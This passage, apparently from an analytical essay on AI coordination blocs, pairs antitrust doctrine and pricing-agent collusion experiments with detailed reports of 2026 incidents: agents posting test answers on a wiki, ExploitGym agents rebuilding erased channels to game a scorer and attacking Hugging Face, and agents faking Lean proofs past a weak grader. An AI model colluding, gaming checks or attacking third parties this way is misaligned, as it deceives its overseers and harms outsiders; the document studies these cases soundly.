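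The ruling covers only subsidiaries that the parent owns completely. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, a law review article from the early 2000s, describes the case law on partial ownership as much less clear. A parent with 60% of the shares can usually choose the board but must share the profits with outsiders, so it controls the subsidiary without fully sharing its interests.

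### American Needle: one company with many interests

*American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) concerned the opposite arrangement, in which competitors acted through a single company. Each team has its own owner, name, colours and logo, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). In 1963 the teams formed a joint company, NFL Properties, to license their logos, and it later gave Reebok the exclusive right to make caps for all 32 teams. American Needle, a cap maker, lost its licence as a result and sued. The league replied that it was a single entity and so could not conspire with itself.

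The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It found that the teams had neither the "unitary decisionmaking quality" nor the single pool of economic power that mark independent action (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2010). The teams could have competed with one another to sell their logos. The Court held that courts could examine the Reebok licence as an agreement among separate firms, but it did not decide that the licence was illegal.

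The ruling was about licensing. A court could be more lenient about scheduling, because teams can't have a season without agreeing on a fixture list. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the opinion appears to let some acts of a joint venture count as the acts of one firm, although the scope is unclear and may be narrow. The government had proposed a more precise rule, under which firms would count as one if they had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their operations and their joint conduct did not significantly affect competition elsewhere, but the Court found it unnecessary to adopt this rule. Still, the case supports defining a coordination bloc "for a given purpose", because the same 32 teams may count as one actor when they schedule matches but as 32 separate actors when they sell caps.

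### The European single economic unit

European Union competition rules apply to "undertakings". An undertaking is an economic unit, which may consist of several legally separate companies. In *Viho* (1996), a ruling close to *Copperweld*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on anticompetitive agreements did not cover arrangements between a parent and subsidiaries that had no real freedom to decide their own conduct.

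But the European concept also increases liability. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it. Unless the parent rebuts this presumption, the European Commission may fine it for a cartel the subsidiary joined. The maximum fine is 10% of the whole undertaking's annual turnover. For a subsidiary with a turnover of €50 million in a group with €5 billion, treating the group as one undertaking raises the maximum from €5 million to €500 million. American courts don't usually hold a parent liable merely because it owns the offender.

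A company therefore benefits from counting as part of a group when its internal agreements are at issue, but may be worse off for it when it is fined. This makes the European classification harder to game, because arguing that it belongs to a group in one case may harm the company in a later one.

### A concentration index for groups

Competition authorities also have to count firms before anything has gone wrong, when two of them propose to merge. They commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent:

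$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$. If they act as two groups of five, each group has 50% of the market, and the index is $2 \times 50^2 = 5{,}000$. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the market goes from well below that threshold to far above it, even though there are still ten firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which falls from ten to two.

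Economists have modified the index for firms that are partly linked, for instance because they own shares in each other. Suppose each firm values a euro of profit at another firm in its group at $\lambda$ euros of its own, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The modified index for the two groups of five is then

$$H = 1{,}000 + 4{,}000\lambda.$$

Even $\lambda = 0.2$ raises it to 1,800. In the formula, coordination is a matter of degree, as it probably should be in a taxonomy of coordination blocs. However, the groups and the value of $\lambda$ have to come from outside the formula. Shareholdings allow a reasonable estimate of $\lambda$, but firms that coordinate secretly do not disclose how closely they do so.

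### Two are few and four are many

Authorities accept a count of firms as evidence because smaller numbers do make collusion easier. The standard theory explains this with a market in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, known as a Cournot market. Firms earn most together if they all hold back output. Each can then gain by secretly producing more while the others keep the price up. With a straight-line demand curve and equal constant costs, the cheat's profit in that round, divided by its profit from keeping to the plan, is

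$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n},$$

where $n$ is the number of firms. Cheating raises a firm's profit by 12.5% with two firms, 56% with four and just over 200% with ten. The temptation grows with headcount even though the firms' goals and information remain the same.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001, published in a journal in 2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler examined how the number of firms affects collusion in laboratory markets. They reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran a new series with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. Markets with two firms showed some collusion. Markets with three tended to produce about the Nash equilibrium output, at which no firm can gain by changing its own output alone. Markets with four or five were never collusive and typically produced at least that much.

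The players might have needed more time. In an earlier experiment, results slowly turned collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth reproduced this for two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the Nash level.

This is the best evidence for keeping headcount as a proxy. It comes from controlled experiments, several teams have found similar effects, and one can count four firms without knowing their intentions. It also fits De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's finding that larger groups of AI agents may fail to agree on a letter.

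But the effect of the number of firms may depend on whether they can communicate. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later studies, two of which report the effect for players who could not communicate. In one of those, the effect was not significant when the players were managers. Outside the laboratory, five producers of the animal feed additive lysine fixed its price in the 1990s and met regularly to maintain the arrangement. Headcount is probably most informative when firms cannot communicate, and it could be a poor guide when many firms share a channel of communication.

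### One pricing system for many landlords

In late 2022 and early 2023, plaintiffs brought a series of class actions against the software company RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They claimed that RealPage's software, which recommends rents, had enabled landlords to collude. Apartment rental has far more than four firms, so headcount alone would suggest that the market is hard to rig.

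The Justice Department brought its own case, alleging that the software set rents using sensitive, nonpublic data from competing landlords. It also alleged that the software had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. If the allegations are true, the landlords had shared information, a way to communicate and some means of holding one another to similar prices. They needed no special agreement about goals, since landlords generally want higher rents.

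*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved a settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage. RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent, and it may train its models on such data only after 12 months. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices, and accept a monitor. The remedy is aimed at coordination capacity, and none of its main terms limits how many competing landlords may use the software.

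The private litigation is only partly over. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. Several states have appealed because the settlements could prevent them from seeking damages, and 25 more states support the appeal, according to Perlman (2026) in *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*. North Carolina's separate case against RealPage was still active when the federal settlement won approval, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

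How much the software raised rents remains uncertain. The formula for paying tenants assumes overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, but the court has not ruled on the allegations. ProPublica cites a landlord in the government's complaint who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That increase also reflects anything else that affected rents at the time.

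### High prices without an agreement

RealPage's customers shared a supplier and gave it their data. In experiments, pricing programs have reached high prices without even that connection. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error what each choice is worth in the long run. Their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and punished a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

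Q-learning was never a very convincing threat in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that it needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. They tested language models, which need no such training. Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and could leave notes for its own next turn, but the two could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not mention colluding or avoiding price wars.

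In 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. When the instructions ended by repeating the profit goal, joint profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have earned. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

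Fish and colleagues then reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices, so such notes at least partly cause the higher prices. In an August 2026 update, they report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents (2024)* found a related pattern in markets with several products, where agents divided the market among themselves.

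High prices are not inevitable, however. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller wins all the customers, so the pressure to undercut is severe. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played each other. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and issued a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level. Both cases had two sellers, so the difference came from how the agents were set up rather than how many there were, just as the voting rules decided the outcome in the simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues.

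These laboratory markets had two sellers, and human players also sometimes collude in markets of that size, so the results don't show whether four pricing agents would still count as "many". Fish and colleagues note that several airlines have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, so real markets may provide evidence on this before laboratory experiments do.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

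If two companies deployed the agents from the first of these experiments in good faith, an American court would struggle to find a conspiracy. Parallel conduct, meaning similar behaviour that arises without communication or agreement, does not by itself violate section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. European law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but still require some contact or cooperation between the firms.

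Two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's signs, and it would be odd to punish one for taking the other's price increase into account. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when setting its own price. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms choose to keep prices high by responding to each other in this way, and that the threat of punishment could deter them as it deters other cartels.

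Turner's objection is weaker for software. A judge can't make a manager forget a rival's price, but could order a company to keep that price out of its pricing agent's input. Bichler and colleagues show that such design choices matter. Such an order would not always work, because in their tests two copies of UCB, a simple algorithm that learns only from its own profits, still kept prices near the ceiling. Bichler and colleagues conclude that authorities auditing pricing agents would have to examine the underlying model, its instructions and how the company deploys it.

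Section 1 therefore excludes groups at both extremes of coordination, those so unified that they count as one firm and those with no agreement. The Supreme Court acknowledged the first gap in Copperweld, where it said that a single firm can restrain trade exactly as much as two conspirators if it has their combined market power.

| Who sets the prices | Do they count as separate firms? | Is there an agreement? | Can section 1 apply? |
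|---|---|---|---|
| A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary | No | Irrelevant | No |
| Competitors who agree on a price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competitors whose pricing agents separately learn to charge more | Yes | No | No |

Customers could pay the same high price in all three cases. Other rules fill part of the gap, since authorities can block a merger before two firms become one, and section 2 still applies to a monopolist. The law is harder to apply to the pricing agents in the last row, although Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

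A taxonomy of AI risk should not make agreement the test of a bloc, because it would then miss a serious type of harm. Courts should be reluctant to infer a conspiracy from similar behaviour when the law can send people to prison, but a taxonomy isn't used to punish anyone. It should still record parallel conduct separately from agreement, because the remedies differ, and cutting the channel between two agents does nothing if they never used one.

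### From companies to AI agents

Competition law's preference for substance over form applies well to AI agents. Seagram had to reorganise its business to change how many companies it had, whereas an operator can split one AI agent into fifty, or replace fifty with one, in a few minutes. A rule based on the number of agents would therefore be even easier to evade than one based on the number of companies. The European idea that those who benefit from unity should bear its burdens also applies to AI agents.

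Merger control is a partial answer to the objection that coordination is visible only after it happens. Officials reviewing a merger can't observe whether the remaining firms will collude, so they use market concentration as a warning sign. Before measuring concentration, they decide which companies belong to the same group. A regulator of AI systems could likewise group agents by who controls them and what connects them, then use the number and sizes of the groups as a rough indication of risk.

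The courts' method is harder to copy for AI agents. In Copperweld, the jury knew who the companies were and who owned them, and had a dated letter and a cancelled order as evidence. The Supreme Court ruled eleven years after the letter. AI agents may run for an hour under no lasting name, and their records may be incomplete or very hard to interpret. An investigator may not know which agents took part, let alone what each was trying to achieve. Treble damages also deter only someone who can pay them, which is one reason some lawyers propose a new kind of legal entity for AI agents.

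The single-entity doctrine also assumes that whoever controls a firm's parts can rely on them to serve the whole firm. Copperweld could replace Regal's managers if they disobeyed, and the managers had good reason to know this. An operator may own all its AI agents but be unable to see what they are doing or correct them in time. A court that extended the Copperweld ruling to such agents would count them and their operator as one actor because the operator owns them, even if the agents were cooperating against its wishes.

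## AI agents that cooperated unasked in 2026

Twice in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents cooperated although the company had meant them to work separately. In May and June, agents taking a timed test left each other answers on a public wiki. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test organised a joint project that grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both incidents count as collusion in the broad sense of cooperation that harms or deceives others, or that goes against the wishes of the agents' principal, the person or institution they act for (here, OpenAI).

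### Notes on a public wiki

Each agent in the first incident was an instance, meaning one running copy of an AI model with its own task and context. It had a web browser and a question that required a number from a public statistics site. After answering, it usually had to wait 10 to 90 minutes for a slightly different version of the question. A full test run had five or six questions. Several instances received the same task at about the same time, but some were further along than others, so an instance on the fourth question could tell one on the second what was coming.

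The agents found that a few small wikis accepted their edits, and they began posting questions and answers there. Most of the activity was on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The first successful edit came on 24 May. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site.

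OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, recovered the edits with help from the wiki's operator and published the full record in September as the Collusion Wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" but disputed that it was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. Volunteers later found other sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that these finds pointed to activity before and after the dates in the original report.

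The published record contains 14,591 saved edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) excludes human accounts and edits without a username, which leaves 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. Press totals are larger, with SiliconANGLE reporting about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and 18,000 altogether, under more than 3,700 names. Part of the gap arises because the 18,000 include posts on sites such as Uncyclopedia, while the record used in the paper covers four wikis running the same software. That can't explain all of it, because the largest of the four, presumably DSEwiki, has 13,372 saved edits in the paper's data, about 3,600 fewer than the press total for that site. Neither source explains the difference.

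None of these figures is a count of agents. Even with a complete record of what the agents wrote, the headcount is only approximate, because an agent could change its name partway through and different agents sometimes used the same generic name.

Many of the 3,099 names also had nothing to do with the exchange of answers. On the evening of 18 June, 753 of them only collected links to a government dataset. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia therefore focused on the 1,201 names that wrote at least once on a page about a test task, and checked that including the others did not change their conclusions. They describe the agents as lasting about an hour, although the median time between a name's first and last edit was two hours. An agent kept no memory after its run, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the pages.

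### How an agent picked a page

The wiki had no useful index, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them. A new agent could find a page by guessing its name or by looking at the list of recent edits. For about a third of the 1,201 names, the first edit about a task started a new page, and for the rest it added to an existing one. When agents added to a page they had not written on before, that page appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time.

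De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia built a model in which agents choose pages using only this list.

1. The model has 1,201 agents, which arrive one after another. Each makes as many edits, on as many pages, as its counterpart in the record.
2. When an agent needs a page it has not used before, it creates one with probability $c = 0.26$, the rate in the record.
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page where that edit was made.
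4. It makes its remaining edits on pages it has already used.
5. Every edit goes to the top of the list and pushes the oldest one out of the last 100.

If a page accounts for $k$ of the last 100 edits, the probability that an agent in need of a new page picks it is

$$P = (1-c)\,\frac{k}{100}.$$

A page with 20 of the last 100 edits has a probability of $0.74 \times 0.2$, or about 15%, and a page with one has less than 1%. Each choice adds another edit to the chosen page, which makes the next agent likelier to choose it too. Some pages therefore become crowded, even though the agents in the model have no information about what any page contains. The resulting crowds are close to the real ones:

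| Names that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the record | Share of pages in the model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The real agents seem to have gone to pages with recent activity rather than to pages where the most agents had written. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, a page with a few past writers was about twice as likely to be chosen as a page with hardly any, but a page with fifty had no further advantage.

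### Names and wording

The agents' usernames followed a similar pattern. The 1,201 names were made of pieces such as "Open", "Agent" and "Helper", with 4,128 pieces in total but only 256 different ones. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too. A model in which each new name copies its pieces from the last 30 names, and invents a piece 7% of the time, produces 252 different pieces, close to the actual 256.

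To study wording, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia picked 17 cases in which agents had two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If $\rho$ is the share of form $A$ among the examples already on the page, the probability that an agent writes $A$ is approximately

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho.$$

The habit terms $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the chances that an agent writes form $A$ or form $B$ regardless of what is on the page. If both are 0.05 and 80% of the examples are in form $A$, the agent writes form $A$ with probability 0.77. Habits were strong for capital letters and number formats, and weak for terms coined on the wiki. When one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent writing elsewhere on the wiki, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore tended to be consistent but different from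 other pages. This fits a majority force of about 1, at which a small lead neither grows nor shrinks.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia consider this a safety problem because an outsider who wrote on the right page early could steer every later agent without access to the model or its instructions. Steering would be easiest where the agents' habits are weakest, as with new procedures or claims about the correct answer.

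### What copying does not explain

The agents' page choices may partly reflect the test schedule. Suppose OpenAI started thirty runs of a task about OECD statistics at the same time. Their edits would fill the list with pages about that task, and the next agent would probably have the same task and need the same pages. It would choose pages roughly in proportion to their share of the list, even if it never read the list and guessed their names. The agents would then be making similar choices because they had the same task, without coordinating. Names containing "OECD" became common on 20 June, perhaps for a similar reason.

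De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia acknowledge that nobody logged what the agents read, so their results show what each agent could see, not what it paid attention to. The schedule is a weaker explanation for the evidence on wording, because no task gives an agent a reason to prefer "R4" to "#4". Researchers could settle the matter by changing the list for some agents and checking whether they choose different pages.

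Copying also can't explain why the agents started helping each other. The first agent to post an answer had no example to follow, and an agent on its fourth question gained nothing by describing the earlier questions. The models are built on the assumption that the agents will write something, and they predict only where and how. They are therefore better evidence about how the cooperation became organised than about why it began.

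When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, the agents put up backups, SiliconANGLE reports. This is one hint that they were more than a crowd with similar habits, because the causal test of collective agency is based on whether a group adjusts to outside interference, as they did. But a handful of agents could have made the backups, so this is weak evidence about the other thousand.

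### A joint project in July

On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws, and intended to isolate them from each other. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

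ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, an unintended flaw in the test. Agents assigned these targets all faced the problem of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board.

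By 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in the attack. Their written reasoning suggests they were mostly looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

One agent soon took on much of the organising. It had a large budget left for its run and inherited the notes of another agent with the same task. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this one. Other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and they assigned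 participants to specialised "lanes". None of the coordinators had formal authority, so their assignments depended on others accepting them.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A file could have an "owner", and an agent could post a "hold" to stop others from changing something or a "veto" to block a proposal. When one file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent looked for a precedent for replacing it without permission, announced a countdown, and went ahead when no one vetoed. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules did not always work well. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

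As the board grew, its main list became too long to read comfortably, so one agent created a personal inbox and asked others to leave their replies there. Another agent had tried this about five hours earlier and never received a message. This time others used the inbox, and at least one agent explicitly copied the idea for itself. The laboratory experiments on agreement suggested that an operator might get larger groups to coordinate by changing what each agent has to read, and here the agents made such a change themselves.

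### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some experiments could reveal how the scorer worked but might cause the agent running them to fail its own task or crash. The main organiser assigned other agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer's own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer apparently ran the experiment. A second volunteer worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but other agents persuaded it that its own chances might already be close to zero. A third announced a risky test and never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat it.

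These decisions were probably less selfless than they sound. Many volunteers believed they had already seen the solution to their task in a way that would disqualify them, so they had little to lose by helping. This belief was common on the board but mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up the check they were worried about, and some volunteers may have given up runs they could have passed. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too great.

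Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many fell into more than one group. If the classifier was roughly right, far more agents joined because they shared a problem than because of orders or loyalty.

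Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it concluded that the activity was malicious. A second agent continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The group's own rules also sometimes restrained its members. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first complied. But no agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

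### How reliable is the account?

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI readers may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and that deliberate deception is also possible. The accounts of assignments and sacrifices therefore call for more caution than the message count.

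The transcripts seem to cover nearly all the agents that used the board. When the investigators chose 100 messages at random, their AI agents identified the writer, or likely writer, of 99. The coverage of events is narrower, since OpenAI chose the dates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their scope. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment.

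### Copying compared with planning

A multiplicity taxonomy would put both incidents in the single/multi cell, since one company had delegated to many AI systems. But the agents coordinated very differently in the two incidents. On the wiki, they mostly left information for later agents, and nothing in the analysis suggests that anyone directed the overall effort. In the July incident, nearly 25,000 of about 63,000 messages were addressed to particular agents, which could reply, accept work or object.

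The time agents had together may explain much of the difference. Most of the wiki agents never overlapped, and it is hard to keep a promise to an agent that no longer exists. Many of the July agents ran for several days, so they could remind each other of commitments and wait for results. This gave them at least a weak way to hold members to a plan, the part of coordination capacity that the wiki agents mostly lacked.

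The contrast may look sharper than it was because the Collusion Wiki contains only what the agents wrote to each other, whereas Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. Some of the wiki agents may have had plans that don't appear in their messages. Copying also contributed in July, as the spread of inboxes shows.

It is unclear how much the July group depended on its coordinators. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and the attack lost momentum. But the group also lost many ordinary members at that moment, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

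### Training agents to work together

Nobody asked these agents to cooperate, but OpenAI had trained some of its models to do so in other settings. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in interviews in September that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to work toward goals together. Understanding AI, which reported his account, concludes that the models did not develop these habits spontaneously. Brown said that earlier models, trained to reason alone, were distracted by incoming messages and seemed to prefer working by themselves.

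This makes coordination capacity partly a product of training. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the July agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from other agents as instructions. The investigators did not test this explanation. The evidence is even weaker for the agents that wrote on the wiki, because the sources do not establish how OpenAI had trained them.

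If training does matter, a regulator could learn something about coordination before an incident. Predicting what a thousand agents will do together would be hard, but a developer knows whether it rewarded them for working in teams. A regulator could also ask whose messages the developer trained them to trust, because an agent that readily takes on work from a colleague may do the same for a stranger's agent, or for a human pretending to be one.

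### What the number of agents added

The July incident supports the argument that coordination matters more than headcount. OpenAI knew roughly how many agents it was starting, and that number would have been the same with or without a shared channel. The channel let about 1,200 agents combine their discoveries and pursue projects that none of them had been given. Without it, OpenAI would have had tens of thousands of separate attempts at a test, some of them dishonest.

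However, a list of existing channels alone would not have revealed the risk. Agents had also used a message board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the software they had been writing on. Less than a day after the first of the new runs began, agents were communicating again. They started two boards about five hours apart, as Wijk and colleagues note, and the second soon became much more popular. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued in Import AI (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate and form an "ad hoc collective". An assessment of coordination capacity should therefore include how likely agents are to find a new channel.

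Headcount affects this likelihood. Suppose each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way to communicate and telling others about it. The chance that at least one of $n$ agents does so is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is about 10% for 100 agents, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. The real chance is unknown and the agents were not fully independent, but a channel that is very unlikely in a small test may be almost certain in a large one.

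Once the agents had a channel, a larger group could do more work. Doubling the number of agents does not usually double their speed, however, because they duplicate tasks and get in each other's way. Economists commonly model a group's speed as proportional to $N^\lambda$, where $N$ is its size and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Understanding AI cites an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Growing from 50 agents to 1,200 would then make a group about five to nine times as fast, rather than 24 times. The estimate may not apply to July, when most of the agents ran on another model and also had their own tasks.

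Other evidence suggests diminishing returns. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, increasing the number of agents from one to ten produced the largest gain. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up with more time. But researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley found a task that a team could finish and a single agent could not, even with plenty of time and resources.

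The July experiments on the scorer suggest one reason why a team might succeed where a single agent can't. An agent that ends its own run to learn how the scorer works can't use the result, but other agents in its group can if the result reaches them. A group can therefore try things that would be pointless for one agent, however long it ran. The 50 or so agents on the board in its first few hours already had a channel and a common problem, but they could lose far fewer members to these experiments than the 1,200 that eventually joined.

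## Whether copies of one model form one group

About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on the same model. This suggests a shortcut for classifying coordination blocs, treating all copies of a model as one actor. Copies share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, so they may well have similar aims and be able to predict each other easily. But each copy also has its own task and context, which could be enough to bring copies into conflict.

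A Google DeepMind experiment tests the shortcut, although the researchers set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the results in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

### A hundred copies and a weak grader

Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The statements ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technology site tbreak adds that the agents had the same core instructions but that each received a random persona with its own mathematical speciality.

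The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for everyone to study. Under the instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to get around the grader would earn no credit.

The grader was weaker than this warning implied. It searched for a few forbidden commands, checked that the agent had not changed the fixed part of the file, and confirmed that Lean accepted the file, but it did not check whether the proof established the intended statement. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an agent could leave the text of a theorem untouched and change what its symbols meant. This is like "proving" that 2 + 2 = 5 by first defining "5" to mean four.

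The run began at 11:18, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly proved 37 of the statements. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and discovered a way to fake proofs. By 12:43 the agents had "solved" the remaining 34. The trick spread mostly through the library, where agents looking for useful techniques found the fake proofs, worked out how they functioned, and copied the method into their own notes.

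The scoring rule encouraged cheating, because the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently. Each accepted fake left honest agents with fewer problems to work on. One honest agent saw fake proofs being accepted and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete using real proofs, but began cheating after a cheating agent claimed a problem before it could.

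### The agents that objected

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four categories. Nine cheated without much hesitation, five cheated after first refusing, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed.

One agent, prover-beta, checked the library, worked out what had happened and warned three others. Another, prover-rho, confirmed on a test file that the trick worked but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others staged a boycott or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored. The agents also could not delete a fake proof or penalise whoever had submitted it, so the objections did not save any of the 34 problems.

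The 24% figure understates how common opposition was, because only 38 agents knew there was anything to oppose. Of these, 63% objected and 37% cheated. The same proportions can't be assumed for the other 62, because an agent that inspects other agents' proofs closely enough to spot a fake may also be unusually likely to object to one.

The 14 cheats did little as a group. Some shared templates for fake proofs, but they also raced each other for the same problems. The whistleblowers were closer to a coordinated group, since many of them warned others or called for joint action, though prover-rho did most of its work alone. The categories sort agents by what they did, so agents in the same category did not necessarily act together.

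All 100 agents ran on one model and still split, which shows that a shared model is not enough to make agents act as one. The experiment does not show what divided them, though the personas, the difficulty of each agent's current problem, or the proofs it happened to open may have mattered. According to tbreak, the same split appeared in other runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But the experiment had no comparison group with several models, so it can't show whether copies are more or less united than a mixed group.

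### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

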